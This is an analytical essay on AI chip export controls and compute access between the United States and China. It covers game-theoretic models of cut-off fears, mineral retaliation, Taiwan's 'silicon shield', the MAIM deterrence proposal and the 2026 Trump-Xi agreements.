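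Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so war today is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it. Its rival is arming quickly, and next year that chance will be 30 per cent. The rival could then expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it would leave the other state at most 40 in any settlement. The declining state does better by fighting now. If its chance were going to fall only to 45 per cent, it could still hope for a settlement of up to 55 and would have reason to wait. The threshold is a shift of 20 points, which is the two sides' combined cost of war. (The sum assumes that the long run matters more to the declining state than anything the rival could pay it this year.)

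Advanced chips might shift the military balance, and refusing to sell them is a far less destructive way to prevent that than war. But nobody knows how much military advantage 100,000 chips provide, so cautious officials can always assume the worst.

Both sides of a compute deal have a commitment problem. The buyer cannot prove that it will keep its army away from the chips, and the holder cannot prove that it will keep supplying them in a crisis, when a threat to stop is most valuable. Renting out compute eases the holder's worry, but the user then has to worry that the holder will cut off access. The clauses on tribunals and time limits in an access treaty are meant to make a cutoff harder, and they would be tested most in a dispute over something like Taiwan.

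### A guarantee that backfires

A guarantee could make matters worse, as a simple model shows. A state acts against a chokepoint if the probability of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is greater than the loss from acting. Acting could mean retaliating, smuggling, building a rival industry at great expense or, at the extreme, using force. Suppose that the loss from acting is 45.

| Situation | Chance of a cut-off | Loss | Expected loss | Does the state act? |
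|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Guarantee | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Guarantee, and dependence doubles | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | No |
| Guarantee, and dependence triples | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | Yes |
| Guarantee, dependence triples, and a reserve covers half the loss | 0.2 | 150 | 30 | No |

In the fourth row, the state trusted the guarantee, stopped developing its own supply and became more exposed. If the chance is 0.2, dependence can grow to 2.25 times its original level before the state acts. If dependence triples, the guarantee has to bring the chance below 0.15 to keep the state from acting.

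The model is too favorable to guarantees because it treats the chance of a cut-off as independent of the loss it would cause. A holder gains more by threatening a user that depends on it heavily, so a cut-off may be more likely where it would do more harm. The model also leaves out the holder's own fears. Restricting mineral exports carries far less risk and expense for a government than an invasion, so the fear of a cut-off should lead to many smaller responses long before it leads to a war.

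### China's own chips

China has had four years to respond to the October 2022 controls. The National Bureau of Statistics counted 324 billion integrated circuits made in China in 2022 and 484 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 49 per cent, or 35 per cent if measured from 2021, before a slump. The total includes everything from washing machine chips to AI processors, all counted equally, and most of the growth came in ordinary chips that the controls do not cover.

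Spending on chipmaking equipment fits Copeland's theory better. Sales in China rose from $28.3 billion in 2022 to $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Chinese firms bought early partly because they expected the United States and its allies to restrict more equipment.

China's campaign to make its own chips began before the controls, however. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and added a second round in 2019. The third round, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two together. The controls may explain some of that increase, but the AI boom would have been a reason to spend more anyway.

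China remains far behind in leading-edge AI chips. Huawei's output is a small fraction of NVIDIA's, and part of it has relied on processors from TSMC. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to the hardware limits, citing DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American companies in early 2025. DeepSeek's example complicates that argument because the company reported training the model behind its breakthrough on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, chips that NVIDIA could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success may owe as much to that year of access as to the later restrictions.

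China also came to depend on foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. Chinese companies rented on that scale because American law didn't treat rental as an export. The November 2026 rule put much of the rented share at risk. This is close to the fourth row of the table, except that China's access relied on a loophole rather than a guarantee.

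### Retaliation with minerals

China controls chokepoints of its own, and it has used them soon after American moves.

| American or allied step | Chinese step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: Dutch licences for lithography machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 days |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: wider chip and equipment rules | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 day |
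| 2 April 2025: worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: blacklists extended to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth rules | 10 days |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | 24 November 2026: ban on gallium and other minerals stays suspended | None taken |

The timing strongly suggests that chip controls provoked some of these steps. The licences of April 2025 were a response to a tariff, so guaranteed access to compute would not have prevented them. China was able to retaliate because it makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also credits the mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025.

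The last row does not fit the idea that every new control leads to retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry said the November rule violated the understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. It then extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. President Xi Jinping faces a party congress in 2027 and has reasons to want quiet relations. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

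The chokepoints that the United States and China each control have given them something like a guarantee of access, though no court enforces it. In the truce of November 2025, each side suspended some of its controls, and each can restore them if the other does. This arrangement is crude and short-lived. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Six months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed a new Chinese promise to address shortages of those minerals.

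### What Chinese buyers did when sales reopened

In the three months to April 2025, NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips, its model for China. Washington then stopped the sales, but allowed them again in July. In the three months to October, the company sold about $50 million of them. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had not come in because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

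Chinese companies still wanted American chips. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that they had ordered more than two million H200s, which are much stronger than the H20, for 2026, while NVIDIA had about 700,000 in stock. But the Chinese government discouraged H20 purchases and reportedly held up H200s at customs.

Beijing acted much like a government trying to avoid the situation in the fourth row of the table. It let companies have some foreign chips but would not let them rely on American supply again. On this evidence, a guarantee might not triple China's dependence, because Beijing would limit that dependence. But a guarantee might not calm the rivalry much either, if Beijing kept preparing for a cut-off whatever Washington signed.

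Distrust of American supply was only one motive. The H20 was a weak product, and protecting Huawei's sales suits Chinese industrial policy. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over possible back doors in the H20, and mentioned calls in the US Congress for chips to report their location. A treaty's verification measures could raise the same alarm, since the owner of a chip that can prove its location may suspect that someone else can turn it off.

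### Does Taiwan's chip industry protect it?

The gravest act against a compute chokepoint would be a Chinese attack on Taiwan. *Silicon Shield* (2001), by the journalist Craig Addison, popularised the idea that Taiwan's chip industry makes such an attack less likely. War would wreck the fabs, or at least cut them off from the foreign machines and materials they need, and China would lose along with everyone else.

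Cutting China off from Taiwan's best chips weakens that shield, because a country that cannot buy them loses less when they disappear. China's rivals, who depend on them for nearly all their AI compute, would lose far more. In the model, export controls increase the loss that China is trying to escape and reduce what it would lose by acting. They would also blunt the threat that Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021), to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, because losing the plants would punish China heavily only if it still needed them.

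Several facts count against giving chips too large a role. China still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, and its claim to the island is decades older than TSMC. Chatham House notes that China's leaders call unification a historical mission and refuse to rule out force, and that Chinese exercises have rehearsed a blockade. It doesn't regard the leaders as gamblers, but it reports that some analysts worry that using force would now do less damage to China's reputation because of the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran. China's motives for unification would remain even if it could buy every chip it wanted. China also hasn't attacked in the four years since the controls began, though that is a short period and many other things could explain its restraint.

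The shield is also supposed to give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, but American dependence on TSMC has not made that support automatic. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, after Trump called arms sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China.

Guaranteed Chinese access to Taiwan's best chips would slightly strengthen the "silicon shield", but it would do so by supplying the army that Taiwan needs to deter. Access to older chips and rented computing would be better because China would still lose something valuable in a war but would gain less from the access in the meantime.

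### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rather rely on threats than on promises of access. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened power could steal secrets, sabotage the training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each power would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the world to some extent.

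MAIM is an answer to Powell's problem. If a shift in power is too dangerous to allow, and no promise can make it safe, the weaker side threatens to undo the shift before it is complete. The proposal pairs this threat with close tracking of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation warned, among other objections, that an attack by one nuclear power on another's data centres could escalate. Jason Ross Arnold adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government may miss an algorithmic breakthrough, which requires no new construction, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence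 can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

Timing is another difficulty. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can yet prove that all copies of a trained model are gone. Sabotage can delay a training run, but bombing the data centre after the run may achieve nothing. That gives an attacker a reason to strike early, when its evidence is weakest.

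Strikes on computing also hurt bystanders, as they did in the Gulf during the Iran war. The shared data centres an access treaty would create might make sabotage less attractive, since an attacker would be destroying its own allowance. For the same reason, they would be harder to threaten, so a government that relied on MAIM would have grounds to keep its rivals' largest training runs out of them.

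### The case for keeping supply concentrated

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments may one day decide that AI development has become too dangerous to continue. They could then restrain it only if they knew where the chips were. That is feasible today because chip production and use are so concentrated. If every country built its own chip industry, governments would have many more factories to watch and more parties to persuade. Barnett therefore wants states to preserve the concentration, partly through export controls on chipmaking machines.

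Barnett argues that governments should discourage direct chip sales to small buyers but promote cloud access, which would let many people use the hardware while it stayed in a small number of places. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also supports cloud access, but as a way to give poorer countries more computing power. Gomes warns that bans push users towards smugglers and unaudited providers. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips in about eight months. Gomes argues that monitored, subsidised cloud services would keep more of the activity where governments can see it.

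Concentration also creates the fear that Copeland describes. A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers has good reason to replace them, and Chatham House sees the spread of national AI projects as a response to American unpredictability. A credible right to rent compute could slow that spread and so prolong the concentration that Barnett values, while refusing access unconditionally would probably shorten it.

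Better algorithms limit how long concentration can help. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two. Barnett would restrict some research to slow this down, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. Any such regime also needs Washington and Beijing to inspect each other, so a supply policy that wrecked their relations would defeat its purpose.

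### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and access to chips was not part of what they agreed.

| Meeting | Outcome on trade | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods"; promises on rare earths | None on the American list |
| Washington, September | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods; truce extended to 10 January 2027 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
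| Shenzhen, November | No start date for the tariff cuts | Agreement that AI should stay under human control |

The Board of Trade's remit seems to rule out advanced chips. Before the September summit, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the list of summit outcomes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the dialogue and the channel but nothing on chips. Xi came closest to the subject in the talks, where he said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J.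 Trump* (2026).

In the same list of eight outcomes, both presidents, with Iran in mind, repeated their May agreement that nobody may charge tolls on international waterways. By then the United States was taking 25 per cent on H200 chips bound for China. No legal rule connects the two, but the contrast shows how much easier it is for rivals to agree on passage through a strait that neither owns than on access to chips that one of them controls.

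The AI dialogue deals with accidents more than with supply. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and asked Washington to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan.

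These steps could reduce the danger that one side mistakes an AI accident for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports analysts' view that the new working groups may stop disputes from escalating, even though the September summit brought no breakthrough. But the steps do not address the risk of a cut-off, which the United States increased with its remote-access rule a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved.

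Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Trump seemed to distinguish the most advanced chips, which he would withhold from China, from weaker ones that American companies could go on selling, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Beijing could plausibly get at most a promise on the weaker chips, and Trump might not be able to keep it. The truce expires on 10 January, and a Democratic Congress takes office the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects members of the new Congress to press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on high-end chips.
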